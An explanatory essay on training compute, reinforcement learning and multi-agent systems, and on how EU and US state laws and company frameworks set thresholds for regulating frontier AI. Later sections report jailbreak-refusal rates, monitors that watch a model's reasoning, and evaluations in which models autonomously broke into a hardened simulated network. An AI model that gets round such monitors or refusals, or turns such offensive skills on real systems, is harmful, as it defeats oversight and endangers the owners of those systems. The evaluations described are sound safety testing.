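# Reinforcement learning, multi-agent AI and the thresholds used to regulate frontier models

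## How models are trained and run, and where the law draws its lines

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws and company policies that cover the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and computer code, answer questions and operate other software. A few developers build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require such developers to assess the dangers of their models and report serious incidents. Under most of the early rules, whether a duty applies depends on training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to produce a model.

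People disagree about whether that is the right trigger. Some would keep it as a first filter. Others would look at a model's dangerous abilities, the size and spending of the company behind it, or what finished models do in use, alone or in groups. Much of the disagreement depends on technical facts about how developers train and run models.

### One model, from raw text to a team of agents

Suppose a company wants a model to write software. It starts with a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the company feeds the network text and code in small pieces called tokens, and the network predicts each next token. A training program measures the error in each prediction and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced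 it. After trillions of predictions, the model can continue almost any passage, including a half-written program, but it is not yet much use for carrying out requests. If given a bug report, it may well produce a second bug report instead of a fix, since bug reports often follow one another on the web.

Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic step. A common rule of thumb gives the total for pretraining:

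training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting a token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, or four. Suppose the coding model has 200 billion parameters and the company trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold in European law and well below the one in American state laws.

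Post-training is everything the company does to shape the model after pretraining. Part of it is more imitation, using examples of good answers to requests. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses scored attempts instead. The company collects thousands of programming tasks that a computer can score, such as a code base with a known bug and a set of tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. Say the model makes sixteen attempts at one bug, and four of them pass. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the choices in those four attempts more likely and the choices in the other twelve less likely, and moves on to the next task. Nobody has to show the model a correct repair, so it can find methods that weren't in any example. For the same reason, training strengthens whatever raised the score, whether or not the engineers intended it.

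RL also takes computation, much of it to generate the attempts. If the company uses a tenth as much computation for RL as for pretraining, the running total rises from 1.8 × 10^25 to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That small increase may take the model from continuing bug reports to fixing bugs.

Inference compute is the computation used to run a finished model. By the same rule of thumb, each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 4 × 10^11 FLOP for this model. Running the model does not change its parameters, but a user can get better results by using more inference compute. For example, the model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make ten attempts and keep the one that passes the tests.

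The model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, the company adds a scaffold. The scaffold is ordinary software that reads the model's output, carries out the commands in it (such as opening a file or running tests) and returns the results to the model as new text. This loop repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out.

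A bigger job can go to several agents working together, called a multi-agent system. One copy of the model splits the work into parts, several others write code, and another reviews it. Each agent's input now includes text from other agents, so a mistake or a bad plan can spread from one agent to another. The agents can also have different owners. For example, the team might place an order with a cloud provider's agent that runs on another company's model.

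Suppose the team has ten agents and each generates ten million tokens. The whole job uses about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/450,000 of the compute used in pretraining. The compute thresholds in force apply to training, so running the model adds nothing to the legal count, however much compute the job uses or however many copies the company runs.

### Why early policy counted computation

In 2023, policymakers wanted to regulate a few models that might be dangerous, most of which did not exist yet, without burdening everyone else who trains neural networks. Training compute looked like a good way to identify those models, for both scientific and practical reasons.

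The scientific reason was the scaling laws. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues reported in 2020 that the prediction error of language models falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, and that the curve holds over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In their fit, using ten times the compute efficiently lowers the error by about 11 percent. Models with lower error also tended to do better at translation, examinations and programming, and for several years the models trained with the most compute were usually the most capable. It was therefore reasonable to infer ability from compute, but Kaplan and colleagues measured prediction error in pretraining, not danger, and their curves did not cover RL on scored tasks.

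In the preamble to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, legislators wrote that thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, its capabilities and the systemic risk that comes with them (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*). This standard is useful because a threshold can be tested against it and found inadequate.

The main practical reason was timing, because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it begins, when there is no model to test. *Recital 112* of the preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the computing power up front. A provider must therefore notify the authorities within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, which can happen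 well before training ends. Similarly, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines frontier developers to include anyone who has begun to train a model and intends to use enough computing power to qualify.

SB 53 also contains the most explicit list of criteria a legislature has set for a regulatory trigger. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can determine before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how complicated that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because an outsider without access to the developer's records can only estimate the figure.

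Compute is also a proxy for money. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model at the EU threshold at tens of millions of euros, far more than a student project or a small firm's customer-service model would cost, and described the developers of such models as a handful of companies. California's legislators likewise wrote in their findings that they wanted to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. But the group of companies above a fixed threshold can change. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers, by June 2025. Far fewer were above 10^26.

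The drafters seem to have expected this, because they left the threshold open to revision nearly everywhere. The first American version was explicitly temporary. In Europe, the Commission can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. New York and Illinois each require an agency to recommend updates to the law in a yearly report, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively. So far, the thresholds have not changed.

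### The triggers in existing law

The US compute threshold first appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models were subject to federal reporting. Until the Secretary did so, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23. The much lower biological threshold reflects an early recognition that the same amount of compute can mean different things in different fields. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days, though real training runs do not reach it.

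President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the notice to Congress that contains the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), but three states have since adopted its compute threshold of 10^26. California used it first, in SB 53. New York followed in the final version of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Illinois was third, with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, calls the threshold definitions in the three laws materially identical. All three count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well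 as for the original training run.

The European threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act, as it stood on 27 July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (text reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page).

| Rule | Training-compute line | Company-size test | Main duties | In force | Official text |
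|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26; above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Report training plans, security measures, ownership of the weights and results of adversarial tests to the federal government | Signed 30 October 2023; revoked 20 January 2025 | Federal Register |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Above 10^25, as a presumption of high-impact capabilities | None | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
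| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue | All: publish a transparency report at release; report critical incidents within 15 days. Large: publish and follow a safety framework; send the state summaries of risk from internal use | 1 January 2026 | California Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue | As in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also file a disclosure statement every two years | 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
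| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue | All: transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours. Large: yearly disclosure statement and summaries of internal-use risk; from 1 January 2028, a safety framework and a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027 | Illinois General Assembly |

The European dates come from the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and the Californian date comes from the law firm Alston & Bird. The Illinois date comes from *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the vendor Carahsoft, which also lists 6 July 2026 as the date the governor signed the act.

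The EU and the three states use the compute thresholds in the table differently. The EU's underlying test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP is evidence that it does. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The three states define a frontier model by its training compute, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below their threshold, does not qualify whatever its capabilities.

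The hypothetical coding model, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is therefore presumed to be a systemic-risk model in Europe but is not a frontier model in California. Its status in California would be the same even if the company earned $10 billion a year, because the state laws use revenue only to separate large developers from smaller ones among those that have already crossed the compute threshold. Smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports and report critical incidents, but the main fines in all three statutes apply only to large developers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

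European penalties are heavier. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

How accurate a threshold needs to be depends partly on the duties it triggers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them requires a regulator to approve a model before release. If a harmless model is above 10^26 FLOP, its developer has to do some extra paperwork. Illinois also requires an audit for large developers, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A dangerous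 model below the threshold escapes these duties. Because the duties are so light, missing a dangerous model is more worrying than including a harmless one. That would change if legislators required something like a licence at the same threshold.

### Capability thresholds

Developers' own safety policies mostly use a different trigger, the capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The developer tests, for example, how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and compares the results with levels set in advance. Rijo describes three such policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement abilities against levels called "High" and "Critical". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published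 in September 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has Critical Capability Levels with security requirements attached. The companies choose the levels and, for the most part, run the tests. The state laws, which use compute to determine which developers they cover, build on this practice by requiring each large frontier developer to publish a framework describing its capability thresholds and how it assesses models against them.

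The federal government has also moved toward classifying models by capability, though only in cyber operations. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop classified tests of these capabilities, and the results determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The summary of the order in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions no amount of compute. The scheme is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service points out that it would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

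### Two open questions

These triggers differ, but they all impose duties based on a measured property of a model or of the run that produced it. The coding model suggests two ways this could go wrong. Most of its usefulness as a programmer came from a stage that added about a tenth to its total compute. If real models are like this, legislators need to know whether a threshold applied at training still identifies the capable ones.

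The other problem is that even a perfect measurement of a model's ability would not show how the company runs it. The company can run its model as a single assistant that suggests code to a human programmer, or as ten agents that hold passwords, spend money and take instructions from one another. The model's parameters and its score on any test of the model alone are the same in both cases. The state laws define catastrophic risk by what "a frontier model" does in a single incident, which fits the assistant better than the team of agents. So it is also disputed whether the risk lies in a model's ability, however it is measured.

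## The case for keeping training compute as the first filter

People who defend compute thresholds mostly agree with their critics that training compute is a poor measure of danger. But they argue that a regulator cannot study every new model closely, so it needs an easy way to choose which ones to study, and they think nobody has found a better way than counting FLOP.

Heim and Koessler first made this argument in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), while at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They regard compute as a rough guide to what a model can do and a rougher one to the harm it might cause, so they would use it to decide which models to investigate, not which safeguards a model needs. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model for dangerous abilities, and the safeguards would depend on the results. A regulator may also require some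 precautions as soon as a model exceeds the threshold, but the developer should be able to drop them if they prove unnecessary. Under this proposal, most AI law would not depend on compute.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, gives the threshold an even narrower purpose. It treats the threshold as a tool for "anticipated" risks, meaning dangers from abilities that models don't have yet but may soon develop, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. If the most heavily trained models so far have proved harmless, the regulator sets the threshold just above them and requires tests of every model that crosses it. If the next generation also proves harmless, the regulator raises the threshold again. For harms that already exist, such as fake sexual images of real people, the article recommends other rules.

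This argument assumes that the first dangerous models will be among the largest. If they are, compute doesn't have to predict how dangerous any particular model is. Transformer had decent grounds for this assumption at the time. The leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. They also arrived in waves of models with roughly equal abilities and similar amounts of training compute, such as GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1.

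### Why compute and not a better measure

Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests and direct estimates of risk track danger more closely than compute does. They reject both as a first filter because a filter has to work early and with little effort, and thorough tests take a lot of skilled work on a finished model. A filter based on the number of users would come even later, because that number is only known after release.

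There is no standard method for counting training compute, but supporters of a compute threshold think the details matter little while the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of a factor of two equals about six months of growth. That is accurate enough to identify frontier models, but the method matters a great deal to a company whose training run ends just under the threshold, since a different count could put it over.

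Large training runs are also hard to hide. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so ten thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^26. If a company rents that many chips, its supplier knows and could confirm the amount of computing without seeing the model, though how well such checks would work is disputed. Transformer adds that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it when there is a good chance of getting caught.

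Heim and Koessler argue that, with a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who evades the threshold by using less compute ends up with a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. They treat better algorithms as gradual progress, not evasion. But their argument holds only if developers can't easily make up for the missing compute, and RL may let them do so. A developer who can pretrain a smaller model and recover the lost ability with a short RL stage avoids the threshold while losing very little capability.

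Defenders also say that thresholds protect small companies. Transformer argues that if regulators dropped the filter and measured dangerous abilities directly, every developer would have to run expensive tests on every new model. Most of those tests would be on models that nobody expects to be dangerous, and only the largest companies could easily afford the tests. The AI policy researcher Yo Shavit likewise argued in 2026 that FLOP limits protect smaller models.

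This argument works well against a proposal to test everything, but less well against a filter based on money. The article dismisses spending on a model as a worse guide to performance than compute, yet it relies on the close correlation between compute and cost to show that thresholds spare startups. If compute and cost are that closely correlated, a spending threshold would select nearly the same models.

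### Repairs for reinforcement learning and long running times

In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with RL to reason at length before answering. A chart in the announcement showed its score in a mathematics competition rising with more RL and with more inference compute. Neither kind of growth fits a rule designed around pretraining, and the rule's defenders have proposed several changes. The hypothetical coding model, with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of RL, is a useful test case for them.

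The simplest option is to count RL compute, as the EU and the three states already do. Heim and Koessler advised against this. The scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, so they saw no empirical basis for a total that includes later stages. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Many firms also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and someone would have to recount the compute each time.

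The point about size holds only while post-training stays small, so the case for counting its compute gets stronger as RL spending increases. Counting also covers one use of long running times, in which a developer has a model work on problems at length and then trains a successor on the best results. The preamble to the AI Act includes the generation of such synthetic data in cumulative training compute, so this extra work adds to the total counted under the Act.

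But counting RL compute doesn't help when RL uses little compute and is effective. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If RL improved the coding model as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, the model would perform like one with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, well above the American threshold, but its official total would still be 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

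A regulator could allow for such gains by lowering the threshold. To include every model that post-training might raise to the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP, it would divide that figure by 20, the top of the range, and set the threshold at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European one. Heim and Koessler agree that better algorithms are a reason to lower thresholds over time, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute. But they also see reasons to raise them, since regulators may learn that the models just above a threshold are harmless, and more small organisations cross any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. The right level also depends on how many people would misuse a model and how well society could cope if they did, which training compute does not measure.

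Lowering the training compute threshold would still leave out what happens after training. Transformer suggests that regulators could count inference compute too. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, explains that this would be awkward because regulators would have to identify dangerous uses rather than dangerous objects, as they do now. The coding model might be under the threshold for a customer who runs it for a minute and over it for one who leaves it running for a week. Its developer couldn't know the total in advance, so the threshold would lose the main advantage of using compute.

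Ord therefore looks for a repair on the training side. He starts from a rule of thumb for converting one kind of compute into the other:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is given 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the four extra orders of magnitude are equivalent to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of training compute. The model then performs like one trained with about 10^26.8 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. He warns that many techniques stop improving long before inference compute is scaled up that far. Models have to learn in post-training to use such long running times well, so Ord suggests a second, lower threshold at that stage. The rules would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP, and also every model above, say, 10^24 FLOP whose post-training lets it benefit from long running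 times.

Under this scheme, the coding model would count as a frontier model in America if its RL stage taught it to reason at length. Ord admits that the scheme is more complicated and has fewer clear cutoffs, since somebody must decide how much of this post-training is enough. A larger problem is that training models to reason at length has become routine by 2026, so the lower threshold would apply to nearly every serious model. In effect, the scheme would cut the threshold a hundredfold. The European Commission estimated in 2024 that a run at 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros. At that rate, a run at 10^24 costs a few million, which plenty of startups can raise.

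Transformer offers another fix, taken from versions of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The rules would cover models above set levels of compute and spending, plus any other model with similar capabilities. The article calls this "a bit of a fudge", which seems right, because nobody can tell whether a model has similar capabilities until someone has tested it. The European Commission's power to designate models below its threshold has the same weakness.

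### Anthropic's 10^25 proposal and David Sacks's objection

Most of these repairs bring smaller companies under the rules. The remaining one pairs the compute threshold with a test of company size. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published in June 2026 mainly for the US federal government, proposes to cover only developers whose models require more than 10^25 training FLOP and who also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic's public summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also says the rules should apply "only" where both the compute and size conditions hold.

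The state laws already pair compute with the same revenue figure to set large developers apart, and a federal draft called the Great American AI Act adds a revenue threshold for frontier developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Anthropic's compute figure, however, is a tenth of the American one, and its proposed duties are heavier than those in the state laws. Developers would publish a risk report every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator, and Anthropic wants the government to have some way to block or deter dangerous releases. Including the wrong companies would therefore be a more serious mistake than it is under the state laws.

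In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked to the press. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks it would include companies it shouldn't. He asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier in a post on 17 October, partly reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

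EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks addressed the subject again on 30 November. He argued that the costs would fall on smaller firms and independent developers, while well-funded laboratories could absorb them and gain an advantage. The proposed threshold is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP that the article associates with leading models. Transformer defends thresholds by citing the same concern about startups, so Sacks and the defenders disagree mostly about where to set the threshold.

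The company-size condition addresses his objection for today's startups. Anthropic's framework does not cover a company that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP, earns $50 million from AI and spends $200 million on research. It also does not cover a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's very large model. EconoTimes does not mention the condition in its account of his remarks.

Sacks was attacking the bill, though, which is a separate document from the framework. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads federal affairs at Anthropic, describing the bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the bill keeps both of the framework's conditions, it exempts startups too.

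The word "eventually" is harder to answer. Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry, and a run of 10^25 FLOP gets cheaper every year. As ordinary software companies add AI to their products, more of their income may count as revenue from AI. Quite a few companies could then meet both conditions without coming near the frontier. A yearly review could prevent this if the agency can change the thresholds. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises the leaked bill as rigid because only Congress could strengthen its rules. His examples concern standards for evaluators and for safe models, but if the coverage criteria were equally rigid, Sacks would have a fair point.

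Even then, a company with $500 million in AI revenue can afford an evaluator and two reports a year. The stronger part of the objection is that a large company could face duties meant for the leading developers while its models used a hundredth of the leaders' compute. That depends on how much compute the leaders use. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has disclosed that most of its recent frontier models took no more than 10^26 FLOP, including RL. If a threshold of 10^26 would miss most of a leading developer's models, that is a good reason to set it lower.

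The size condition has its own drawbacks. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can pay for a 10^25 FLOP run many times over, so company size rather than the FLOP figure would decide most cases. A small company that built a dangerous model would also have no duties under the framework.

### If compute and ability come apart

Anthropic concedes that the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Heim and Koessler likewise say that if the scaling laws stop holding, regulators will need to combine compute with other measures. They suggest using capability evaluations to find the most capable models and user numbers to find the most widely used ones.

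Defenders of the compute threshold also have to concede that it must miss very few dangerous models. Only models above the threshold are tested, so testing can correct the filter when it flags a harmless model but not when it misses a dangerous one. If RL allows developers to build dangerous models with far less compute than the threshold, the threshold can't be defended as merely a first filter, because a first filter is supposed to find those models.

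Each way of reducing the threshold's misses gives up some of its original advantages. A much lower threshold would cover the small developers it was meant to spare. Capability tests for models below the threshold come later and cost more than measuring compute, and someone still has to decide which of the many small models to test. Choosing by company size avoids that problem, but then compute plays little part in the selection.

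Training compute could still serve as a floor for regulation. However good RL becomes, there is presumably some level of training compute below which a model cannot do catastrophic harm, and exempting models below that level would spare most students, hobbyists and small firms. But a floor that low would not single out the few models at the frontier, as legislators wanted the threshold to do in 2023.

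## The case for judging models by what they can do

Capability thresholds are meant to separate dangerous models from harmless ones directly. If the worry is that a model could break into company networks, a network security expert should test whether it can, and the developer's duties should depend on the result.

The main attraction of judging models by what they can do is that it doesn't matter where the ability came from. The hypothetical coding model learned to fix bugs through RL. Finding a bug is also a large part of exploiting one, so the same training could make it good at hacking. The American compute threshold would miss this model, but a good hacking test would detect the skill whether it came from pretraining, RL or a better algorithm.

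The same is true of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's outputs. The small model gets much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost, so it can fall well below any compute threshold. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the legislature removed that provision in March 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

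A capability test also gives the developer some idea of what to do next. A model that can hack needs different safeguards from one that can help make a biological weapon, and a FLOP count doesn't show which of these a model can do.

Most leading developers already judge models by what they can do. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. One of Anthropic's applied to a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon of mass destruction. OpenAI's equivalent compares the model's help with what a novice could do using the tools available in 2021, so the threshold doesn't rise as AI tools improve.

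### How OpenAI applied its framework to Astra

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model rated "High" significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model rated "Critical" creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development, whether or not it plans a release. Neither definition refers to compute. OpenAI addresses laws that use compute in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which notes that the *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

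In the cyber category, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical. The first is that the model can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from beginning to end when given only a high-level goal.

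OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July 2026, as High. In August, it wrote that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, Astra. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August 2026. On this version, Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far fewer tokens, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it built an attack on a hardened browser that ran commands on the user's computer when the browser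 opened a web page. It also found a way to go from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

None of these tests had a pass mark that settled the rating. OpenAI decided that the results together met the definition, which took some judgement because one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber risk, also found large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate in finding and exploiting flaws was 100 percent, compared with 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular did not see successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The evidence was therefore mixed, and OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

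The safeguards covered both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with hacking. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), it refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company initially limited advanced cyber use to a small group of testers and added automated monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. This monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

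OpenAI also delayed some large RL runs for future versions of Astra until it had made the training environment more secure. It restarted the largest on 28 August. This is the sort of response a capability threshold ought to produce, since the next gains would come from RL. But it isn't clear how much of the delay was due to the threshold, because the Hugging Face incident in July had already led the company to pause some training.

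A company that writes its own thresholds can also change them. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, as Astra approached the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards don't say how sure the company must be that they work. That omission matters for a model like Astra, which still complied with 8.5 percent of the jailbreaks. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that rate meets the framework's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

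### Effective compute and when to test again

A developer also has to decide when a model has changed enough to need new tests. Early company policies used effective compute for this. It is the amount of training compute that an older, standard method would need to match the new model's performance:

effective compute = training compute × gain from better methods

Suppose the company's last tested model had an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The coding model took only 2 × 10^25 actual FLOP to train, so it ranks lower by raw compute. But if better algorithms and RL make it perform as well as a model trained by older methods with nine times the compute, its effective compute is 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, six times that of the last model tested.

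That would have called for new tests under all three of the best-known early policies. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) set the trigger at a twofold increase in effective compute. Anthropic set it at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed for sixfold in its 2024 framework. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned new tests after several months of progress in fine-tuning, in case a model improved without another large training run.

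These rules have mostly disappeared. OpenAI left the doubling rule out of its April 2025 framework, and Google DeepMind dropped its multiple in later versions. Anthropic still had the factor of four in version 2.2 of its policy, which was current in December 2025. It has since reorganised the policy around regular risk reports, so it has probably dropped that rule too.

RL makes effective compute hard to determine. Training on programming tasks might improve a model's programming as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, without improving its performance in biology. The model then has one effective compute for programming and another for biology. A developer can only estimate either figure by testing the model, so the developer might as well test for the dangerous ability directly.

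### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, ran the clearest independent test of the Critical cyber threshold. It uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. That network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had planted a route for the attacker to find, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

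The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes its next result, on a range with stronger security and no planted route. The range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

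According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the company's accounts and permissions were split among three separately administered parts of the network, for corporate work, management and research. Internal traffic was signed or encrypted, administrators had a dedicated workstation, and security software ran on the machines. Each model started on a computer with common hacking tools and a network connection, but no passwords. It had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research network, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. The institute gave it no guidance beyond that objective.

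| Model | Result | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

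The result has several limitations. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test doesn't show what a member of the public could do with them. That is the right choice for a capability threshold, because the developer needs to know how dangerous the model would be if the safeguards failed. The simulated company had no security staff watching for intruders, so the test doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection. The designers also turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Real companies usually have cloud services and many users, which give an attacker more ways in but also more to search through.

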